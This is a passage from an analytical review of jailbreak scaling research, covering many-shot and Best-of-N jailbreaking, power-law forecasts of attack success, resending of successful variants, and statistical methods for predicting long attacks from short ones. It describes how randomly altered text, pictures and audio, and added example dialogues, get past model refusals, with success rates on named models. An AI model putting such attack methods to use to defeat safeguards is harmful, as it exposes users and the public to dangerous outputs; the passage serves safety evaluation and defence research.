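| 0.4 | −6.82 | 1.72 | 31 | 34% |

From these early results, a tester could reasonably forecast that behaviour will change somewhere between about 15 and 35 examples, and that prompts with 64 examples will usually fail, but not whether a prompt with 24 examples will usually fail or usually be safe. A modest error in estimating the turning point causes a large error in the predicted failure rate near that point, where the rate matters most. Knowing the exact probabilities would help, because the three curves differ at short lengths, but only if the true curve has one of these shapes.

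When Arora and colleagues forecast the curves of their small models, their Bayesian formula was more accurate than the power law only when they fitted no more than the first 5% of each curve. With the first 10%, the formula's average error was 4.4% and the power law's was 4.2%. With the first half, both were 2.9%. The Bayesian formula seems most useful when there is very little data. For the real models they report only fits to whole curves, so their results do not establish how early one could have forecast a real many-shot jailbreak.

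Both laws also measure evidence only by the number of examples. Li and colleagues found that the weight of evidence depends heavily on its form. They gave nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses and measured how far new tosses then moved the models' estimates. A list of the tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses would for an ideal observer, while a summary of the same results carried as much as 9 to 151 would. A model can therefore give the same answer to two prompts but respond quite differently when further examples are added to them. When three of the models first reasoned in writing, either form carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. The discount that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to models answering immediately may therefore not apply to models that reason first.

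The order of the evidence can also matter, even though adding it up gives the same total in any order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that language models roughly follow Bayes' rule, but that their estimated probability of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random sequences of examples, which would hide any such effect.

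### Averages over questions

Neither Bigelow and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues shows how the probabilities for individual questions changed as examples accumulated. For each combination of prompt length and steering strength, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples, and they also drew the target questions at random. Arora and colleagues built 50 long prompts for each model and question set, and their formula describes the expected probability over such prompts.

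Sudden switches at different points for different questions could therefore produce the S-curve, just as they could produce a power law. If 5 of 100 questions had switched by 8 examples, 51 by 24 and 99 by 64, the average would follow the first table, and N* would be the number of examples by which half the questions had switched.

The average is misleading even for a milder mixture. Suppose every question follows an S-curve with γ = 0.9 and an exponent of 0.6, but half start at log-odds of −3 and half at −9. At 24 examples the average is 50%, with one group at 96% and the other at 5%. The average also rises more gently than either group's curve around its own turning point. At 8 examples the average is only 27%, but the first group has already passed 50%. A developer who limited prompts to 8 examples because the average turning point was at 24 would leave half the questions exposed.

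Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. They compare this with studies of human judgement, in which individuals depart from the optimal answer but their average comes close to it. The comparison is apt, but a safety team often needs to know about individual questions, since an attacker can choose the one on which the model's behaviour changes first.

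Other researchers' results suggest that the effect of steering can differ greatly between questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied the same steering method to Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions from the collection that Bigelow and colleagues used. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. Their measure is equivalent to the log-odds between the two answers, which Bigelow and colleagues' formula shifts by the same amount for every question.

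In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a similar spread on 40 question sets and two models. On sets that were hard to steer, the questions often fell into two clusters, and sometimes one cluster moved the wrong way. The effect also depended on incidental features, such as whether the intended answer was "yes" or "no".

These studies used older models, and their basic tests did not vary the number of examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also chose question sets on which they expected steering to work well, so reversals may be rarer in their data. Even so, a single shift a·m is better read as an average response across questions than as the effect on each one.

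Bigelow and colleagues recorded a probability for each prompt, so they could narrow this down by plotting the individual values at the average turning point. Values clustered around 50% would suggest that most questions turn gradually and at about the same point. Values split between near 0 and near 100% would suggest that they turn at different points, although some of the spread might come from the choice of examples.

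## Best-of-N jailbreaking: success rising with the number of attempts

The persona experiments did not settle how results for individual questions change beneath an average. Best-of-N jailbreaking allows a closer look, because a researcher can record when each request first gets a harmful answer, then resend the successful variant to see whether it still works. Hughes and colleagues did both in December 2024. The law they fitted predicted the results of long attacks fairly well, but the successful variants usually failed when resent.

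### Up to 10,000 attempts on each request

Hughes and colleagues sent randomly altered copies of each request to eight text models, making up to 10,000 attempts per request. They also tested six models with pictures of the written requests and four with spoken recordings, allowing up to 7,200 attempts. The main runs used temperature 1.

GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. Human review matters because ASR@N is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers, and one flag is enough to count the request as broken. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 answers to each of their requests without altering the wording.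 The success rate was 100% according to a keyword check and 50% according to a language model judge.

Hughes and colleagues report these success rates for six of the text models. The last two columns give the exponent b of the power law that would pass through each pair of neighbouring rates.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | b, 100 to 1,000 | b, 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
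| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.24 |

When the researchers sent each request once in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one request in 159 (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal states that produce harmful answers. Pictures worked less well than text on the same model. After 7,200 attempts, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded for 56% of requests with pictures and 87% with text.

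All these models are from 2024. The conference version of the paper adds OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the models the attack can break. In the discussion under their announcement, the researchers reported a 69% success rate against o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% against GPT-4o-mini.

### What the forecast got right

If the power law −ln(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b) held exactly, the last two columns of the table would be identical. For four of the six models, they differ by at most 0.02. Of the other two, GPT-4o-mini's line gets steeper and Claude 3 Opus's gets flatter.

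The researchers attribute the flattening for Opus to their procedure. Their program stopped trying a request as soon as the judge flagged an answer. If human reviewers then overturned the flag, the request counted as a failed jailbreak, even though the program had attempts left.

The text forecasts, which used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success rates after 10,000, had a mean error of 4.4 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues also used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast success rates after 7,200 attempts for pictures and audio, with mean errors of 6.3 points for pictures and 2.5 for audio. The mean error across all three kinds of input was 4.6 points. Assuming no change after 1,000 attempts would have given a mean error of about 15 points for the six models in the table, so the law predicted most of the later growth.

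A forecast error of a few points can still be large relative to the share of requests on which the attack fails. The forecast of the success rate for GPT-4o was 5 points too low, so it implied that the attack would fail on about 16% of requests, when it actually failed on 11%. A developer relying on the forecast would have overestimated the number of failures by over 40%.

The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often. Hughes and colleagues attribute this partly to their calculation, which assumed that requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts would never be broken. But of the roughly 37% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were unbroken at that point, the attack broke about two fifths by 10,000 attempts.

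The researchers then assigned each unbroken request a small random chance of being broken, mostly well below the lowest chance they had estimated for any broken request. This cut the forecast error from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With pictures, however, the same correction made the forecast 32 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose true rate was 33%, and 26 points too high for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose true rate was 25%. The long-range forecast depends heavily on assumptions about the unbroken requests, and a short attack provides little evidence about them.

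Forecasts from fewer attempts are less accurate. Biroli found that a power law fitted to 100 attempts was far off when extrapolated to 10,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* (2026) proposes another way to forecast from small samples.

The forecast also covers only an increase in the number of attempts, with the same requests, model, type of alteration and surrounding text. On Cygnet, a commercial model with several added defences, Hughes and colleagues first reached a success rate of 5%. After they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, the rate was 67%. A curve fitted to the first results could not have predicted this increase.

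Combining attacks also shifts the curve, though in a more orderly way. The researchers placed 100 example dialogues before each altered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the kind of combination that worried Anil and colleagues. The examples alone had a success rate of only 6%. The combined attack reached 74% after 218 attempts and 89% after 6,000. Plain Best-of-N needed 6,000 attempts to reach 74%. The combined attack's two points imply an exponent of about 0.29, close to the plain attack's 0.27–0.28, so the examples seem to have lowered the line without making it much steeper.

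It is less clear whether a defence can change the exponent. In the discussion of their announcement, Hughes and colleagues say circuit breaking changed the exponent "a bit" compared with ordinary Llama 3. Llama 3 is an awkward baseline, though, because its curve levels off at the end.

### A curve made from shuffled runs

In a single run, each request adds one step to the success curve, at the attempt where it first gets a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 124 of the 159 requests, so its curve would have 124 small steps. The published curves are smoother because Hughes and colleagues shuffled the recorded attempts for each request, noted which attempt was now the first to succeed, and averaged the results of 100 such shuffles.

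If a request is first jailbroken at attempt 500, its record contains 499 failed attempts and one success. After shuffling, the success is equally likely to be in any of the 500 positions, so the average gives the request a 20% chance of having been jailbroken by attempt 100 and a 50% chance by attempt 250. The averaged curve rises in a straight line, although the original record has a single jump at attempt 500. The rates for 100 and 1,000 attempts in the table above are averages of this sort, which is why they don't correspond to whole numbers of requests.

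Because the attempts are independent, shuffling their order is a sensible way to estimate a typical run, but it makes the averaged curve start too high. Each record ends with its only success, so shuffling can move that success earlier but never later, and the averaged curve meets the original staircase only at the end. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 63%, while the shuffled records of long runs would give about 85% on average.

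A curve that starts too high and ends in the right place is too flat, so a line fitted to it will underestimate success rates at larger numbers of attempts. This may be another reason the forecasts were too low. The published rates for small numbers of attempts are probably somewhat too high as well. The final rates at 10,000 attempts are not affected, and the staircase would have looked fairly smooth from a distance anyway because it combines so many requests.

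### Sending successful variants again

The resending experiment gives more direct evidence about the local boundary. Hughes and colleagues took the variants that had produced harmful answers and sent each of them another 100 times, at temperature 1 and at temperature 0. For text, the average share of harmful answers was as follows:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
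| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The two columns average about 29% and 33%. The paper's text gives several other averages, which differ from one another and from these figures.

To interpret the numbers, let v be the chance that one particular variant works, so that p is the average of v over a request's variants. An attacker who keeps only successful variants will find the effective ones more often, in proportion to v, so the expected success rate on resending is

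mean of v² ÷ mean of v

This rate differs between cases that have the same p of 1% and therefore the same Best-of-N curve. It is 1% if every variant works 1% of the time, 100% if one variant in a hundred always works and the rest never do, and 25% if four in a hundred work a quarter of the time and the rest never do.

The measured rates show that some variants of a request are much more likely to succeed than others, so success isn't purely a matter of chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with half of the requests after 250 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 0.3% per attempt for a typical request. The variants that succeeded against it worked 46% of the time when sent again, over a hundred times as often. The results at temperature 1 don't fit purely step-like boundaries either, since nearly every successful variant would then have kept working.

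An average success rate of 25% could mean that each variant works about a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of the successes came from variants that always work and the rest were flukes. The audio results look more like the second case. When the researchers sent successful recordings to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times each, the average success rate was about 15% but the median was only about 2%. So most of the original successes were flukes, and a minority of the recordings worked often.

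Some of the apparent unreliability may be due to the judge. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges repeatedly assess jailbreaks of five open models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. A judge that randomly misses harmful responses could make a variant that always works look less reliable, but the judge would have to miss nearly all of them to produce a median of 2%.

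### The split at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the averages rose only slightly, but the variants split into a group that nearly always worked and a group that almost never did. The model answered harmfully by default for roughly a third of the successful variants and refused by default for the rest, where the original success had depended on random sampling of the model's words.

This split is fair evidence of sharp boundaries in systems that run at temperature 0. It is weaker evidence about the model's underlying tendencies, because removing the randomness would produce a split anyway. Suppose one variant has a 40% chance of getting a harmful answer at temperature 1, another has a 60% chance, and the outcome depends mainly on the first word of the reply. At temperature 0, the first variant will never get a harmful answer and the second always will.

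Commercial models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at this setting. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two differently worded answers can both be refusals, so this variation may not blur the split much, but it could explain some of the variants in between.

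Two other results suggest that the alterations matter separately from randomness in the answers. First, Hughes and colleagues collected 500 answers to each request without altering it. At temperature 1, Best-of-N with the same number of attempts had between 3.5 and 22 times the success rate of this repeated sampling on the three text models they compared. At temperature 0, repeating the unaltered request barely raised the success rate for any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Second, Best-of-N still worked at temperature 0. Its success rate was lower than at temperature 1 by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between.

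Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) independently found the same effect in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They also removed the randomness from the answers, and tried 25 random variants of each of 450 harmful requests. The variants raised the success rate by up to 11–21 percentage points on models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. In one example, changing a single character turned a refusal by Llama 3.1 8B into a harmful answer. Because the answers had so little randomness, this is good evidence that a boundary separates the two almost identical inputs.

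### Small changes to a successful recording

Audio allows finer changes than text, because a recording can differ very slightly from another that sounds the same. Hughes and colleagues started from recordings that had broken Gemini 1.5 Flash and measured how often slightly different versions worked:

- The same recording, sent again, succeeded 14.6% of the time.
- A fresh copy made with the same alterations succeeded 9.7% of the time. It sounded identical, although more than half of the values in its waveform were slightly different.
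- A version with "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end succeeded 2.5% of the time.
- Speeding up the original speech by 10% cut the success rate to about a tenth of what it had been.

These numbers are evidence against graceful degradation. A difference that no listener can hear removed a third of the attack's success, and a polite phrase removed most of it. The changes made the model safer here only because the researchers started from recordings that had already jailbroken it. If a tiny change can move an input out of the region where the model fails, the reverse change can move it back in.

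However, the figures are averages over many recordings, so they do not show that the boundary is step-like. A fall from 14.6% to 9.7% could mean that every recording became about a third less effective, or that a third of the effective ones stopped working completely.

There is also little sign that safety weakens steadily as recordings become less like normal speech. Changing one property at a time raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points, and varying volume and pitch over wide ranges showed no strong trend. The test is imperfect, since a heavily distorted recording may be hard for the model to understand, which would lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to safety.

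### Predictable requests and unpredictable variants

The difficulty of individual requests was much more consistent. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each took to break, then compared the rankings between models using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of text models. Repeat runs on GPT-4o-mini gave 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models were almost as similar as rankings from repeat runs on the same model. Circuit breaking was the exception, with correlations of 0.3–0.5, and may protect against a different set of requests.

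The number of attempts needed was far less stable than the ranking, and often varied by several orders of magnitude for the same request between runs and models. Chance explains a good part of this variation. If each attempt has exactly a 1% chance of success, about one run in twenty will succeed within 5 attempts and another one in twenty will need more than 298. Attempt counts can therefore vary widely even when the ranking is stable.

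Within each run, the counts were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, without separate clusters of easy and hard requests. Schaeffer and colleagues later attributed the power law to a similar spread in the requests' single-attempt success rates. This is encouraging for forecasting. The total grows steadily because there are always some slightly harder requests, and tests on one model give a reasonable idea of which requests another will fail on first.

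But a request's place in the ranking reflects its average over all variants, and a very hard request may still have a few variants that work every time. Hughes and colleagues looked for features that identify such variants and found nothing useful. Language models given lists of successful and unsuccessful text variants identified no difference between them. For audio, the researchers trained classifiers on 1,804 recordings, half of them successful. Given one success and one failure, the best classifier would pick out the success 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

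Successful alterations did not carry over to other requests either. The researchers applied the same 480 audio alterations to every request, and no single one worked on more than 4% of them. Someone who knew which alterations had broken one request would have learned very little about how to break the next, even if they could have guessed fairly well which request would fail next.

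## The Best-of-N curve taken apart request by request

In a Best-of-N attack, the chance that every attempt on a single request fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over a test set follows something close to a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiments, traced the difference to the mix of easy and hard requests in February 2025, two months after Hughes and colleagues described the attack. This explanation matters for the dispute over gradual failure because it implies that a Best-of-N curve would be smooth whatever the boundary around each request looked like.

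### From single requests to the average

Each independent attempt multiplies the chance that a request is still unbroken by 1 − p, where p is its single-attempt rate, so after N attempts that chance is (1 − p)^N. It drops below one in a thousand after 10 attempts if p is 50%, and after 688 attempts if p is 1%. The attack success rate for a whole test set is one minus the average of these terms:

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

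where E is the average over requests. An average of exponential curves need not be exponential. The simplest exact example has values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average is an integral:

E[(1 − p)^N] = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

In this example, 10% of requests remain unbroken after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. After the first few attempts, this is a power law with exponent 1. If p were 50% for every request, the first attempt would still break half of them, but only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts and practically none after 99.

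If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first attempt on a request succeeds half the time. When the first 8 attempts on a request have failed, the ninth succeeds 10% of the time, and when the first 98 have failed, the next succeeds 1% of the time. As with the rock of mixed atoms, the rate falls because the easy requests drop out first and leave the hard ones, while the p of each request stays the same.

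The average over just three requests can look roughly like a power law. The table shows the chance that an attack has succeeded on each of three invented requests, followed by the average.

| Attempts N | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | ASR@N | −ln(ASR@N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% | 1.77 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% | 0.60 |
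| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00002 |

Up to 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the value in the last column by about 1.7, as a power law with an exponent of 0.23 would. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts divides it by 2.7, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 divides it by more than 8,000. By then only the hardest request matters to the average, which falls exponentially because the value for that request does.

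Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in the record of Best-of-N attacks on 159 requests and in data from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues had models make 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. In both datasets, the curve for each request or problem fell exponentially, while the average generally followed a power law.

The exponential curves are less of a discovery than they may appear. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated each one from the number of attempts and successes, using a formula that treats all attempts as interchangeable and so could not have shown whether a model weakened or hardened during the attack. They acknowledge that "independent attempts" does not quite describe the jailbreaking data, because Hughes and colleagues sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped after a success, but they regard this as a minor correction.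 Independence is a reasonable assumption anyway, since every attempt was a separate conversation.

The mathematics results are useful because they don't involve refusals. The exponents for the open Pythia models rose from 0.19 at 70 million parameters to 0.37 at 12 billion. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law of this kind for coding and mathematics problems by assuming that failure rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves that can be bell-shaped or U-shaped. Repeated attempts at tasks of varied difficulty can evidently produce such a curve even when no safety behaviour is involved.

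### The hardest requests set the exponent

After N attempts, an attack has broken most requests with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. As N grows, the curve increasingly depends on how many requests have p near 0.

Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of requests, meaning the share of them per unit of p. Then, for some positive constants b and C,

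f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) near p = 0

if and only if

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b) for large N

Γ(b) is the gamma function, which here is a number that depends on b. The success curve approaches a power law exactly when the density of very hard requests is a power law, and either exponent determines the other. The evenly spread example has f(p) = 1, so b, C and Γ(b) all equal 1 and the formula gives 1/N.

The "only if" half requires two mild conditions, that the density does not oscillate wildly near zero and that no group of requests has a p of exactly zero. If 10% of requests were impossible to break, for example, −ln(ASR@N) would level off at about 0.105 however long the attack continued.

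For the six text models with a power law, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.26 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 0.49 (GPT-4o-mini). An exponent below 1 means that the density of requests rises as p approaches 0. With an exponent of 0.3, about half of the requests that succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts also succeed less than once in 10,000, and about half of those succeed less than once in 100,000. An attacker would therefore need ten times as many attempts for each halving of the number of unbroken requests.

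The theorem also accounts for Llama 3 8B, whose curve fell faster than any power law. The attack broke every request to this model within the allowed attempts, so there was no tail of extremely hard requests to slow the average curve's fall. Its individual requests followed exponential curves, like those of the other models. In these data, Llama 3 8B differs from Claude and GPT-4o only in how many very hard requests it has, so the lack of a power law is not evidence that it fails less gradually than they do.

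The theorem strictly applies only to an infinite set of requests. A test set of 159 has a hardest request, and once an attack has broken nearly all the others, its average failure rate must fall exponentially. Llama 3 8B may have differed from the other models partly because 10,000 attempts were enough to reach that point. Biroli observed the same shift to exponential decline on 400 requests to a small Qwen model. The hardest request dominated the average after about 100 attempts with the lenient judge, but still did not after 10,000 with the strict one.

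A judge can move the turn so far because its false alarms set a minimum for the measured p. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, no request can have a measured p below about 1%, which removes the tail near zero that the theorem requires.

Biroli also disputes that the tail is a power law. In his model, the single-attempt rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which extremely hard requests are rarer than any power law would imply. The exponent therefore rises with the number of attempts. With the lenient judge, he measured an increase from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

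Such distributions are hard to tell apart over the range that experiments cover. Suppose p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 100,000 and 1. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a spread like this, with a lower limit above zero, does not lead to a power law in the long run. Yet the success rates would be about 9%, 25%, 45%, 65% and 84% after 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. Up to 1,000 attempts, this is close to a power law with an exponent of 0.25. The rates rise by roughly 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts, as the published rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro did between 100 and 10,000 attempts. A fairly straight line over this range is good evidence that requests differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, but much weaker evidence for the exact shape of the tail.

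Measuring the tail directly is also difficult. A request that survives 10,000 attempts could have a p of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20 million. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution to the number of requests in each range of p. For the mathematics data, the resulting exponents agreed closely with those from the curves. The agreement was weaker for the jailbreaking data, perhaps because the attacks had stopped after a success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), including Schaeffer, later tested the fitting method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. On simulated problems with evenly spread values of p, the method overestimated how many had a p near zero.

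### Smooth whatever the boundary

The formula ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N] always produces a smooth curve. Whatever the values of p, the expected success rate rises with every attempt, and each attempt adds no more than the one before. After N attempts, the next one can add at most about 0.37/N, so after 100 attempts, one more can raise the expected rate by at most about 0.37 percentage points, for any model and any set of requests.

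The curve cannot show a sharp threshold on a logarithmic axis either. If the expected success rate is 5% after some number of attempts, reaching 95% takes at least about 58 times as many. The rise is fastest when all requests have the same p, and any mixture of easy and hard requests spreads it over a wider range of attempts. An independent Best-of-N attack cannot produce an abrupt curve, so the lack of one is not evidence that the models fail gradually.

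The formula includes only p, the average success rate over a request's variants, and not the shape of the boundary around the request. Suppose one model has pockets of failure with sharp edges around every request, while another gives every variant of a request the same chance of success. If each request has the same p in both models, their expected success rates over the whole test set will be identical after any number of attempts, so we could not distinguish them even with a better formula.

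If researchers knew the curve exactly for every N, they could work out the distribution of p across requests. They could learn nothing more from it, because two models with the same distribution of p have the same curve. They would know how many requests are easy or hard to break with random variants, but not whether a small change to a failing variant would make the model a little safer or completely safe.

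The horizontal axis is part of the problem, because it counts attempts and doesn't measure how strong they are. In a load test, an engineer increases the force on a beam until it bends or breaks. In a Best-of-N attack, the ten-thousandth variant comes from the same random process as the first and is, on average, no further from the original request. The curve resembles a record of how many randomly chosen loads it took to break each of 159 beams, without the size of the loads. Such a record would show something about how strong the beams were relative to those loads, but not whether they bent before breaking.

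This argument assumes that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues note that this assumption excludes attacks in which each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. An attacker who learns from failures could make p jump partway through, and the success rate could then jump too. The argument also does not apply to many-shot jailbreaking, where adding examples can change p.

### What a straight line rules out

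People who find the power law reassuring have a good reply to part of this argument. The arithmetic guarantees a smooth curve but not a straight line on logarithmic axes, and several plausible sets of requests would have produced a different shape.

The success curves for six models from three companies showed none of the following three patterns. If all requests had been about equally hard, the success rate would have risen from near zero to near 100% within a hundredfold increase in attempts. If half the requests had a 10% chance of success per attempt and half had a one-in-a-million chance, the success rate would have reached nearly 50% within 50 attempts and then hardly moved up to 10,000. If the attack could never have succeeded on a large group of requests, the curve would have levelled off below 100%.

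This finding is about the models and not just the test set, because Llama 3 8B received the same 159 requests and had no comparable tail. Where the distribution of p is stable, a developer can use it to predict the results of attacks too long to run, and several forecasting methods are based on this.

Some of the pattern probably comes from the test set, however. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the tail exists: benchmark designers try to include problems of varied difficulty, neither too easy nor too hard, and researchers pay more attention to data that follow a neat law. If the first is right, part of the exponent depends on how HarmBench's designers chose its requests, and a developer could not assume that the same exponent would hold for the requests that real attackers care about.

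Small changes in which requests are selected can have a large effect on the long-run curve. In the example with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, one request in 1,000 remains unbroken after 999 attempts. Removing the hardest 1% of requests, those with p below 0.01, reduces this to about one in 23 million. The success rate after a single attempt would rise only from 50% to 50.5%, so a short test would give little sign that the long-run curve had become exponential.

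The steady spread of difficulty is also the closest thing to graceful degradation in these results. As attempts increase, the model's safety never fails on the whole test set at once. But this describes the requests as a group, and safety could still fail abruptly on each individual request.

### Prisoners, rats and rules

Demographers have long warned against inferring individual behaviour from a population curve. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, consider people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending falls over time. This can happen even if each person's risk stays the same. Suppose that 80% of them have a risk of 0.06 per unit of time and 20% have a risk of 0.01. The group's rate starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units, because by then about nine in ten of those who have not reoffended belong to the low-risk group.

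New jailbreaks become rarer during a Best-of-N attack for the same reason. Vaupel and Yashin warn that taking population patterns at face value can lead to mistaken policies when a policy's effect depends on how individuals respond. They also construct a case in which the group's risk falls for a while even though every individual's risk keeps rising. An average can therefore hide whether individual risk is rising or falling, as well as how abruptly it changes.

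The same mistake has a long history in research on learning. *Slow or sudden* traces the objection to group averages to the psychologist Krechevsky in the 1930s. In 1956, Estes warned that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts. That paper applies the warning to experiments in which people or animals learn to sort objects by a rule. If each learner discovers the rule suddenly but at a different time, the average will rise gradually.

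Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that the gradual curve in animal learning is largely a product of averaging across animals, and that individual animals often improve abruptly. Harris followed their suggestion to fit a curve to each animal, using rats that were learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often took a while to start responding, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. Individual change may therefore be gradual even though a smooth average doesn't prove it, and the same is true of jailbreaks.

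Memory researchers still make this inference. When people repeatedly see the same list among others, their average recall of it improves gradually, and researchers have generally concluded that each person's memory of it also strengthens gradually. *Revisiting Hebb* points out that the averaged curve does not guarantee this.

Psychologists can look for sudden learning by plotting each learner separately, because someone who discovers a rule suddenly will have a step in their own record. Plotting each request in a Best-of-N attack separately does not help in the same way. Each request's expected curve is smooth regardless of how its variants fail, so researchers have to separate the variants too.

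## Predicting large attack budgets from small ones

If the spread of single-attempt success rates across requests sets the shape of a Best-of-N curve, a developer who can estimate that spread from a short attack should be able to predict the result of a long one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts per request from only 100. The method needs the number of attempts and successes for each request, but not which variants succeeded, so it could work equally well whether safety fails gradually or abruptly around each request.

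### From 100 attempts to 1,000

A tester begins by making n attempts on each request, usually 100, and counting the successes. The share of attempts that succeed is a poor estimate of the true p for the hard requests that matter most in a long attack. A request with a p of 0.1% has a 90% chance of yielding no success in 100 attempts. The tester would then estimate its p as zero, which implies that no number of attempts could break it.

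Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, with a density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). A smaller α means more very hard requests, with p near 0, and a smaller β means more requests with p near 1. If both are 1, the values are spread evenly. The tester can calculate how probable the recorded counts are for any α and β, allowing for luck, and choose the pair that makes them most probable.

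Under this distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after many attempts is close to a constant times N^(−α), so α plays the part of the exponent in the mixture theorem. Dividing the unbroken share at N attempts by the share at n attempts removes the constant and leaves

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

The forecast therefore starts from a measured success rate and needs only one fitted number.

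Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 200 requests and breaks 120 of the requests, so ASR@100 is 60%, and the fit gives α = 0.3. For 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5, so about half of the 80 unbroken requests should break, which gives a forecast of about 80%. Another tenfold increase should break about half of the remaining 40. The table shows the forecasts for this α and for two others that a tester might have estimated from slightly different data.

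| Attempts N | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 95% | 97% |

The success rate is fairly insensitive to α, but the number of attempts needed to reach a given rate is not. Rearranging the formula gives

N = n·((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − target))^(1/α)

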